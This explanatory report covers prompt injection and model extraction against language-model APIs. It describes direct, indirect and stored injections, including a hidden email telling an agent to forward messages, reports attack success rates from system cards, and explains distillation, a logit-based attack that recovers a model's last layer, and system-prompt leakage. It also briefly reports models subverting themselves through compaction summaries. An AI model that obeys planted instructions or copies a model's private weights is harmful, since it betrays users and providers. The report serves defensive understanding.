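# Prompt injection and model extraction against language-model APIs, and the limits of filtering inputs

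## What does a language-model API take in, give out and keep private?

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Many companies that train these models keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send text to the model and receive its output. A business can therefore build a product on the model without having a copy of it.

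Two classes of attack are specific to language-model APIs. In prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in text that the model should treat as data, and the model follows it. In model extraction, an attacker copies a model, or private text it works with, by sending queries and keeping the answers. Neither attack requires breaking into a server, and following one request from start to finish shows why.

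### The path of a request

The provider is the company that hosts the model, and the operator is the company that builds a product on it. The provider gives the operator an account and an API key, a long secret string that the operator's software attaches to every request. The provider uses the key to determine whom to bill and whose limits apply. The key contains no information about who is using the operator's product or why.

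*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a financial assistant to show what goes into a request. The operator instructs the assistant to help with finance and keep its answers short. The operator's software puts these standing instructions, called the system prompt, before everything else in the request, and users normally never see them. A user asks for a company's net income in one quarter, gets a figure, and then asks about "their" operating cash flow. The second question makes no sense alone, so the software sends the earlier question and answer with it. The software also searches a store of documents, finds the company's quarterly results and adds them to the request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

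The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, usually a word or part of a word. Developers mark where the system prompt ends and the user's text begins, and they train models to give the system prompt more weight, but the marks are part of the same sequence. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to data and instructions sharing a channel. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command.

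The model then produces its output token by token. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and this is called hidden reasoning because the provider withholds it or shows only a summary. Some APIs return log probabilities with the answer, which give the probability the model assigned to each token on a logarithmic scale. Some also let the caller adjust the randomness of the output or make particular tokens more or less likely. These features are useful to developers and to anyone trying to copy the model. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), recommends restricting or obscuring them.

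In an agent, a system in which the model acts over several steps, the output may be a tool call instead of an answer. A tool call is text that names a function and supplies its arguments, such as a search query or the address and body of an email. The operator's software, not the model, runs the function with whatever permissions the operator has given it, then adds the result to the token sequence for the next round. Each round can add a web page, message or file that neither the operator nor the user wrote.

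Providers and operators also cap how fast anyone may send requests. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends counting requests per user, key or session, and falling back on the network address or device fingerprint where identity is unreliable. Agents need further caps on tool calls and on outgoing requests to other services. These rate limits slow an attack but don't prevent it. In OWASP's worked example, an attack that takes 10,000 interactions at one a minute lasts about 167 hours, or a week, which gives the defender time to notice. The same attack split across ten keys would finish in under 17 hours, so OWASP also suggests capping total use across all accounts.

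Counting requests is also a poor way to measure load, because a single request to a reasoning model or an agent can require a lot of computing. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide to the newest OWASP list by the security-testing firm Citadelo, therefore recommends token-based cost controls and hard spending caps.

### What an attacker might want

The provider's most obvious secret is the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. Anyone who has them can run the model without the provider. A competitor may not need them, though, because the API's answers reveal the behaviour that the provider paid to develop. *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the US research organisation RAND, describes an attacker who collects thousands of inputs and outputs and trains a copycat model on them for a fraction of the original cost. Hidden reasoning is also useful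 for training a copy, since worked steps tend to make better training material than answers alone.

The operator may also need to keep its system prompt private. A good prompt can contain a lot of technical or professional knowledge, and Vassilev and colleagues note that companies may regard it as a commercial secret. It can also contain details that matter for security. Users' messages, the files they upload and the records that the software retrieves for them also need protection. The operator's own logs can expose all this material. OWASP advises operators to log identifiers and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the retrieved passages, because the text could also leak from a log of the full model input.

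The model's authority to act is also an asset, but an attacker uses it during a tool call rather than copying it. Citadelo gives the example of a tool that summarises email, which needs permission to read messages. If the operator has also allowed it to send them, an attacker who can steer the model can send mail through it, possibly under another person's name. The damage in such a case depends on the permissions the operator granted, and hardly at all on how secret the model is.

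### Injection, extraction and their neighbours

Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack that "exploits the concatenation of untrusted input with a prompt" written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In the direct form, the attacker is the application's user and types in the untrusted input. In the indirect form, the attacker plants it in a web page, email or document that the model will later retrieve. The attacker needs control over that resource but no access to the application, and the person harmed is often the user.

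Model extraction, in its broad sense, means copying a model's behaviour, parameters or private text by querying it. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for extracting details of a model's architecture and parameters, and list the theft of system prompts separately as prompt extraction. RAND uses it for duplicating a model's functionality. The broad sense suits a defender better because all of these attacks work by sending queries and collecting the service's answers. Training one model on another's outputs is also called distillation, a common and legitimate technique when the owner permits it.

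IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* points out that people often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" as synonyms, although the techniques differ. In a jailbreak, a user persuades a model to break its own rules, for example to produce material that its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak aims at content that the model should give to nobody, whereas an injected instruction may request an ordinary action, such as forwarding an email, that is wrong only because of who asked for it. The two categories can overlap, since Vassilev and colleagues class jailbreaks among the attacks that a system's own user carries out but also describe planted documents that contain jailbreaks.

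Ordinary API flaws are easier to set apart. With broken access control, a server sends one customer's records to another because the code doesn't check who owns them. The server should have refused the request, and a programmer can add the missing check.

| Class | Who attacks | What the attacker gains | What the defender can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A user of the application | The system prompt, private data in the request, use of the operator's tools | The user's text, the output and any tool calls |
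| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who controls a page, email or document | Users' data, or actions taken with the user's authority | The retrieved text and its source, and the tool calls that follow |
| Model extraction | One account holder, or several working together | A copy of behaviour, parameters or private text | Queries, answers, volume and timing per account |
| Jailbreaking | A user of the application | Output that the developer's rules forbid | The user's text and the output |
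| Broken access control | Anyone who can reach the server | Other people's data or functions | Requests in the server log that lacked proper authorisation |

The last column depends on good logs. OWASP says these might include times, session identifiers and request rates. They might also record the function, arguments, identity and any human approval behind each tool call, and the passages that each retrieval added to the request. With the retrieval records, an investigator can trace an indirect injection back to the document that carried it and to whoever put the document there. Logs may also include the model's reasoning, but OWASP warns that this is also model output and may not match the computation that took place.

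No party has the whole record. The provider has the token sequence and the account. The operator knows which person was using the product, where each document came from, and what happened after a tool call. In extraction, the attacker does the harm by training a copy of the model on the collected answers, using their own machines, where neither the provider nor the operator can see it.

### Where OWASP and NIST place these attacks

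The third edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications (OWASP, 2026), published in August 2026, ranks prompt injection first, as the list has since it began. Model extraction has no entry of its own. The 2025 edition put both extraction through an API and the training of a functional equivalent under Unbounded Consumption, a category for excessive and uncontrolled use of a model. That category has since risen from tenth place to sixth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's summary, the new version of the category focuses on lopsided costs and the resources that reasoning models consume, which have little to do with theft. Stolen system prompts belong under Hidden Context Exposure, in eighth place, a renamed category that now also covers other hidden context.

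The top ranking of prompt injection rests more on expert judgement than on recorded cases. Citadelo reports that the 2026 list drew on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and gave the incident data a quarter of the weight in the ranking. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to companies' heavy investment in defending against it. That may be right, but the source of the data could also matter, because vulnerability databases mostly collect flaws in named products that a vendor can fix, and an injection that worked once against one company's assistant may never get an entry.

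OWASP also keeps a separate Top 10 for agents. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, another vendor's guide, the LLM list covers a model that is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model has tools, memory and downstream effects. An injection that ends in a tool call is on the border between the two lists, and OWASP advises reading both.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and can control. Its index for generative AI lists prompt injection under all four attacker goals: disrupting a service, corrupting its results, breaching privacy and enabling misuse. It lists indirect prompt injection under the first three. Model extraction counts as a breach of the model owner's privacy. It is indexed under predictive AI, the older branch of machine learning that classifies and forecasts, although the text also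 applies it to language models. For a defender, the taxonomy's most useful distinction is between query access, which is all that extraction and direct injection need, and resource control, which makes indirect injection possible.

### Why the two belong together

Prompt injection and model extraction have different victims and aims, but both can be carried out entirely through requests that the service is designed to accept. In an extraction attack, the key is valid, the account is paid up and the queries are well formed. The provider's terms may forbid the purpose, but the server cannot check it. In an indirect injection, the request comes from an honest customer who wants a document summarised, and the attacker may have no account to suspend. In both cases, the API authenticates the key, runs the model and returns the output, as it does for any other request.

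To stop prompt injection or model extraction, the defender has to judge what a text means or what a series of requests is for. A programmer can't fix the problem by adding a missing check, as with broken access control. Legitimate customers also produce traffic very similar to an attacker's. For example, a company comparing models before a purchase may send thousands of varied questions, and an assistant may forward emails because its user told it to.

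Prompt injection and model extraction can also aid each other. OWASP describes attackers who use prompt injection to collect the outputs they need to copy a model. RAND notes that an attacker can look for weaknesses in a stolen model before approaching the original. The provider doesn't see this testing because the copy runs elsewhere.

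## How does prompt injection reach a model through an API?

A prompt injection reaches the model in the same token sequence as the rest of the request. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, calls that sequence undifferentiated. This is slightly too strong, because markers surround the system prompt, but the model processes those markers like any other tokens.

At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next:

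P(next token | all earlier tokens)

The operator's rules, the user's question and any retrieved web page all reach the model in one sequence of text, which has no separate place for commands. In training, the model learns to usually follow instructions after certain markers and to usually ignore those after others. These are tendencies, like replying in the language of the question, and a passage elsewhere in the sequence can outweigh them.

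### A request inside a document

Suppose a housing association offers its tenants a tool that summarises building reports. The system prompt asks for a summary that covers every section. A contractor writing one of the reports adds a sentence asking any software that summarises it to leave out the paragraph about delays. A tenant then uploads the report and asks for a summary.

The token sequence now contains three requests, from the operator, the tenant and the contractor. The model's training data included many texts in which one person makes a request and another complies, and the contractor's sentence fits that pattern. If the model's learned preference for the operator's text prevails, the summary covers the delays. Otherwise the summary omits them but still reads fluently, so the tenant has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

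The contractor's sentence is an attack because the contractor has no authority over what the tenant is told. Another author might ask summarisers to skip an outdated appendix, and readers might be glad of it. The wording alone therefore doesn't settle whether the model should follow such an instruction, and the model has to infer who has authority from the text and its markers.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

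Websites send commands to databases in a language called SQL, and programmers use parameterised queries to keep a visitor's text from running as a command. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the visitor's text. The database works out the command's structure before it inserts the text, so nothing in the text can change that structure.

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two, as Vassilev and colleagues do, is dangerous. He grants that they look alike. In his example, a recruiter uses a tool to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the tool to approve it. The tool then treats the candidate's data as an instruction, as happens in SQL injection.

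His objection is that the remedy does not carry over to language models. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. The same is true of cross-site scripting and buffer overflows, where data also ends up running as code. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", so a developer has no equivalent distinction to enforce. He sees detecting injections, marking passages as data and training models to prefer instructions as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. OpenAI made a similar admission the same month, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026).

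David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, an old computer-security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises anyone whose system can't tolerate the remaining risk to consider whether to use a language model at all.

The argument is convincing about guarantees, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. A learned tendency can be weak or very strong, and only testing can show which. David C's historical comparison is more worrying. SQL injection was known in the 1990s, yet attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites and few had dealt with the risk. He fears the same thing will happen as companies build language models into most of their software.

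### Direct, indirect and stored injection

The software developer Simon Willison introduced the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 on his blog, where he still keeps a running series on the subject (Willison, 2026). At first, people mostly thought of direct injection, which arrives through the user's own text. For example, a tenant would be attempting a direct injection by trying to make the summariser reveal its system prompt, which the operator has told it to keep private. Asking the summariser to leave out a paragraph would not be an attack.

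Greshake and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave an early systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will retrieve. They pointed out that applications feed models retrieved text and let them call other APIs, so the models' inputs and outputs are no longer controlled and an attacker can affect a user remotely. They classified the possible threats using principles from computer security, then demonstrated them on their own test applications and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

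Since then, agents have given attackers more places to hide instructions. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, lists documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a test report that the AI company published with the model in September, gives an example in which a user asks an agent only to summarise an inbox. One email contains hidden text asking the agent to forward a month of internal messages. If the attack succeeds, the agent forwards them as though the user had requested it.

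The attacker in this example doesn't have to choose a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Each agent that summarises the email gives the attacker another attempt, and each attempt arrives in a different customer's ordinary request.

In a stored injection, the planted text stays in a database, a knowledge base or an agent's memory until a later request retrieves it. Reco, a security vendor, tests user messages, tool output and memory as separate entry points to agents. Stored injection overlaps with indirect injection, but the delay makes it harder to investigate. The request that planted the text and the request it affects may be weeks apart and belong to different accounts. By the time the harm occurs, the text also appears to come from the operator's own records.

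Stored text can cause trouble even when no outsider wrote it. Agents that are running out of context space often summarise the work so far and continue from the summary, a step known as compaction. Willison reports that OpenAI caught some of its models in training using these summaries to subvert themselves. The model wrote the text in these cases, so an operator can't assume that a passage is safe just because the system produced it.

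### Training models to rank instructions by source

Model developers have mainly responded by strengthening the learned tendency. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which the model should follow lower-ranked text only where it doesn't conflict with higher-ranked text. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies* (2026) credits them with the first training-based defence of this kind. Wallace's team used three levels and generated artificial examples in which the levels conflicted. They trained GPT-3.5 on these in two stages, first to imitate sample answers and then with rewards based on human preferences.

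For the housing association's tool, a training example might include the system prompt, a report containing the contractor's sentence, and a correct summary that mentions the delays. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the correct summary more probable. After enough varied examples, the model should also resist planted requests that were not in its training data. The 2026 work extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations near the top, such as a tool result overriding the provider's safety rules, as worse than violations lower down.

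Models also learn to rank the sources of their input without any special training examples. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that much modern training data consists of conversations with labelled roles, in which the assistant almost always obeys the system prompt. Models trained on these conversations learn to give more authority to system prompts and users than to tool output. Their conversations then become training data for later models, which strengthens the pattern.

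This makes the labels a security matter. If an operator's software pastes a web page into the part of the request reserved for the user, it gives the page's author some of the user's authority. Even correct labels help only if the model follows them. StruQ, for example, uses special markers to separate instructions from data, but *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that a model not trained on the scheme may ignore the markers.

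An operator who can reach a model only through its API usually can't retrain it, so they depend on the provider's training. An easy substitute for retraining is to repeat the system prompt after the user's message. According to the same framework, this improves resistance modestly but doesn't help against indirect injection.

Providers now document such rankings, as OpenAI did with the "chain of command" in its GPT-5 system card. However, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evaluations from 2024 and 2025 that found the ranking unreliable in commercial models, which sometimes gave a user's request more weight than the system prompt it contradicted. Developers are still producing training data to address this problem, including *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset meant for the most capable models.

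### How often injections succeed

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a late 2025 baseline from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Some competing models had rates as high as 92%.

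These figures also show that attempts aren't independent. If each one had a separate 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^*k*, or about 38% after ten and over 99% after 100. The measured 63% suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some situations but keep failing in others. An average rate hides that difference, and an operator needs to know which kind of situation its product resembles.

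The system card for Fable 5.1 gives unusually detailed figures. Anthropic tested the model with and without "probes", detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Attacker | Success without probes | Success with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1, 10 and 15 | Fixed set of 1,804 attacks that worked across several models | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
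| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Program trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | As above, with longer training on more varied attacks | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Control of a computer's screen, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Program optimised on the same scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
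| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | Human experts' attacks, developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None, with a further filter on tool calls |

Attack success rates for one model range from 0.07% to 56.87%, and much of that variation comes from differences between attackers. Both coding tests used the same 40 scenarios, but the better-trained attack program succeeded about six times as often. Probes cut its success rate by more than three-quarters, yet it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because real attackers rarely know the exact task in advance and risk detection each time they try again. That reasoning is fair for an attacker working on one target, but less reassuring for an email sent to a thousand inboxes, where no single customer sees repeated attempts. If the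 benchmark's 0.1% success rate for one attempt held for real email, about one of those thousand emails would succeed on average.

The coding results also depend on which model answered. Fable 5.1 has a separate safety filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests, and when a request triggers it, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter had in effect passed requests to a model that was easier to inject, although the requests it let through to Fable 5.1 may have contained milder attacks.

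Fable 5.1 did far better than its competitors on Gray Swan's benchmark. The strongest model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan drew the attacks from public competitions, and Anthropic left out models that had been targets in them, since attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. But the attacks were fixed, and Anthropic warns that a model that does well against known attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones.

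A good score can quickly become outdated. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had withstood all 200 attempts in one coding test. In September, Gray Swan's stronger program succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against the newer Claude Opus 5 when the probes were off. These results show that a score of zero applies to a particular attacker. They don't show that the newer model is weaker, because the tests differ. Opus 5's result on Gray Swan's benchmark also rose from 2.0% after 15 attempts, which The Decoder reported at the model's release, to 4.8% in September. By then Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and had begun counting answers from fallback models.

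Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time after asking it to summarise a website. That figure is the researcher's best result, not an average, so it can't be compared with the rates in the table. Anthropic replied that the agent was working as designed. The disagreement is partly about how much responsibility lies with the model and how much with the permissions the user granted.

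Anthropic has released newer models since these tests. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026), published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported progress against injection in the small Claude Haiku 5.5. This progress matters because companies often use cheap models for repetitive work on large amounts of outside text. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) followed in November, so the figures for Fable 5.1 describe a superseded model.

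### What people have found in the wild

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) identified confirmed examples of planted instructions on thousands of web pages and hosts, across all three of its data sources. Most came from a fairly small number of templates repeated with slight changes, but there were also many rare variants. The repetition suggests that people are reusing each other's work.

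Some of this text plainly has a criminal purpose. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools to attack agents in this way.

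These findings show that people are attempting indirect injection, but the number of pages doesn't measure how many people were harmed. One of the hidden payment requests can cause a loss only if an agent opens the page, the model follows the text, and the agent has permission to spend money without asking its user. Researchers scanning the web can see only the page. The model's response appears in the provider's and operator's records, and the payment may appear only in the victim's account.

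Some harms are also easier to notice than others. A stolen payment leaves a transaction that somebody may dispute. David C adds that attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so failed tool calls can give early warning of an injection meant to trigger an action. The contractor's sentence in the building report involves no tool call. If it works, the only evidence is a missing paragraph, which the tenant would find by reading the full report.

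## What can be copied from a model by querying it?

Model extraction can target a model's behaviour, the numbers inside it, the operator's system prompt, or the reasoning behind an answer. Each leaks for a different reason, and extraction can take anywhere from one query to hundreds of millions.

### Behaviour

Model extraction is older than chatbots. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes attacks on the prediction services that Amazon and BigML then offered. A customer sent a row of data, such as a loan applicant's details, and received a classification with a confidence value. The researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. Using 650 to 4,013 queries per model, they built copies that agreed with the originals on every input they tested. The slowest attack took about 35 minutes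 and used 4,013 queries, which would have cost between 40 cents and $20 at BigML's prices.

The copies could be exact because the models were small and the answers were precise. Logistic regression, one of the types Tramèr's team copied, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. With 20 inputs, such a model has 21 unknown numbers. Each confidence value gives one equation relating them, so 21 suitable answers are enough to work out the whole model. The team found that returning the classification without the confidence value raised the number of queries needed by up to 100 times but didn't prevent extraction.

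Language models are much harder to copy exactly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, distinguish between a copy that gives the same output as the original on every input and one that only performs as well on some kind of task. Methods for exact copying work on small networks but fail on production language models, which are far larger, take tokens instead of numbers as input and contain components that the methods can't handle. Attackers therefore try to match the original's performance on a task. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, trace this work from Tramèr's attacks, through attacks on services built on BERT, an early language model, to attacks on current language-model APIs. Attackers have needed many queries in all of these cases.

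The usual method is distillation, in which the copy is called the student and the original the teacher. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, describe the common form. The attacker collects queries and responses, then trains the student to predict each response token by token. For a query *q* and a response made up of tokens *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, training reduces this quantity:

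loss = − Σ log P_student(*r*ₜ | *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ₋₁)

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, compared with only 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. The student originally learned from ordinary text in the same way. It can have a different size and design from the teacher, and its weights will be different. It can learn only from what appears in the teacher's answers, so it can't directly learn a fact that no query brings up.

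In 2023 several groups reported that models trained cheaply on the outputs of stronger models had nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The results looked impressive at first. In blind comparisons, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

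On tests of knowledge and programming, though, the students did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and raters without specialist knowledge missed the errors. When asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, for example, a student used the same layout as ChatGPT, an introduction followed by a list of differences, but the content was completely wrong. Starting from a larger model helped, but adding more imitation data made little difference. The researchers argued that ChatGPT had gained far more knowledge from its original training than a student could learn from a relatively small set of answers.

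Their narrow copies did much better. A student model trained on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs about facts from Wikipedia came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of that type. A competitor who wants one profitable skill may therefore need far less data than one who wants a general replacement. The broad experiment also points to a problem for providers, because the researchers collected its data from conversations that people had already posted publicly, without querying OpenAI's API.

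Two years later, distillation produced much stronger results on reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller open models on 800,000 samples generated with its reasoning model, R1. Because DeepSeek owned R1, the distillation was permitted, and the smaller models could learn from the full reasoning. The table compares two of the smaller models with R1 and with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers.

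| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The larger student kept most of its teacher's ability on all three tests. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size without a teacher, using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and receives rewards for correct answers. After more than 10,000 training steps, that model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, fewer than the student that had learned by copying its teacher.

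These results contradict Gudibande's team less than they first appear to. The smallest student beat GPT-4o in mathematics but did much worse in science and programming, so it was not a general replacement. The larger students also started from better models than those of 2023, which is the improvement the team had recommended. DeepSeek changed the starting model, the amount of data and the type of answer at once, so its experiment can't show how much each contributed. It does show that imitation can transfer a difficult skill as well as a style.

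Providers can't simply withhold ordinary answers, because honest customers rely on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns totalling more than 16 million exchanges, and the company's response. Anthropic has built systems to recognise distillation and coordinated accounts, and tightened its checks on educational, research and start-up accounts. It is also developing ways to make outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. The company warns that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since an attacker chooses which answers to train on and has little reason to include refusals.

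### Parameters

Carlini and colleagues showed that querying an API can also reveal some of a production model's weights. Their attack recovers the last layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token.

Just before that layer, the model has reduced the whole input to a list of *d* numbers, called the hidden vector. The vocabulary contains *V* tokens, and *V* is much larger than *d*. In a small version of Meta's LLaMA model, for example, *V* is 32,000 and *d* is 4,096. The last layer is a table of weights, *W*, with *V* rows and *d* columns. To score a token, the model multiplies each number in the hidden vector by the matching weight in that token's row and adds the results. In matrix notation, with *h* for the hidden vector and *z* for the scores:

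*z* = *Wh*

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. An imaginary model with five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers shows why the scores give away *d*:

| Token | Its row of *W* | Score when *h* = (3, 1) | Score when *h* = (1, 2) | Score when *h* = (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| D | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
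| E | (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Each column of scores contains five numbers, but they can't vary independently. The third column is the sum of the first two, because (4, 3) is the sum of (3, 1) and (1, 2). Any other hidden vector is a mixture of (3, 1) and (1, 2), so its scores must be the same mixture of the first two columns. Every possible set of scores therefore lies on a plane inside a five-dimensional space. An observer who saw enough columns would find that only two were independent and conclude that *d* is 2.

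The same argument works at any size. If the columns of scores from *n* prompts form a matrix *Q*, and the hidden vectors form a matrix *H*, then *Q* = *WH*. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent columns. The rank of *Q* can't exceed *d*, and it equals *d* when both *W* and *H* have rank *d*, which is nearly always true in practice with enough varied prompts.

Carlini's team checked the argument on six open models whose dimensions they could look up. Their estimates were exact or off by one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

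The plane also lets an attacker recover the last layer, *W*, but only up to multiplication by an unknown *d*-by-*d* matrix, because infinitely many pairs of tables and hidden vectors fit the same scores. In the example above, doubling the first number in every row of *W* and halving the first number in every hidden vector leaves all the scores unchanged. Token D's row becomes (4, −1), the first hidden vector becomes (1.5, 1), and their score is still 5.

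With OpenAI's permission, the researchers then attacked five of its production models. They found *d* for all five, and OpenAI confirmed that the values were correct. They recovered the last layer of the two oldest models, but only estimated the cost of doing so for the other three, to protect those models' weights.

| OpenAI model | Length of hidden vector, *d* | Queries to find *d* | Cost to find *d* | Cost to recover the last layer |
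|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Each query reveals very little, so the attack needs many of them, but they are very short, which keeps the price low. Recovering the last layer takes about ten times as many queries as finding *d*. For the GPT-3.5 models, the estimate is up to 400 million queries.

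In the LLaMA example, the layer's 32,000 rows of 4,096 weights come to about 131 million numbers, just under 2% of a model with 7 billion parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, because the operations between them are non-linear and the argument about planes does not apply. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The value of *d* is more informative, since it tends to rise with a model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

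The result mattered mainly as a warning, because nobody had previously extracted precise internal information from a deployed model of this type. The attack relied on two optional features, one that reported log probabilities and one that let callers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Having both made it about ten times cheaper. The researchers notified the affected companies before publishing and deleted the data they had taken, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Another group had found the same weakness independently, so it probably would not have stayed secret for long.

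Carlini's team left open whether attacks on parameters are more dangerous than distillation. On present evidence they are less dangerous, because a competitor gains more from a student model that can solve difficult problems than from an exact copy of one layer, which can't run on its own.

### System prompts

A system prompt can leak because it is part of the model's input, and models are good at repeating text from their input. They need this ability to quote a contract clause exactly or correct one line of a program without changing the rest, but they can also use it to reproduce the operator's instructions.

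An instruction to keep the prompt secret makes disclosure less likely but, like any other instruction, doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, therefore treat the model as prone to leaks and don't rely on it to protect the prompt. They count it as a leak if the attacker gets the prompt word for word, nearly word for word or in paraphrase. The attacker may get the prompt from one response or piece it together over several exchanges, which a defender may be able to detect by linking those exchanges.

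Extracting a system prompt takes far fewer queries than the other kinds of extraction, because a prompt of a few hundred words fits in a single reply. Copying a model's behaviour takes at least thousands of answers, and that volume may attract attention.

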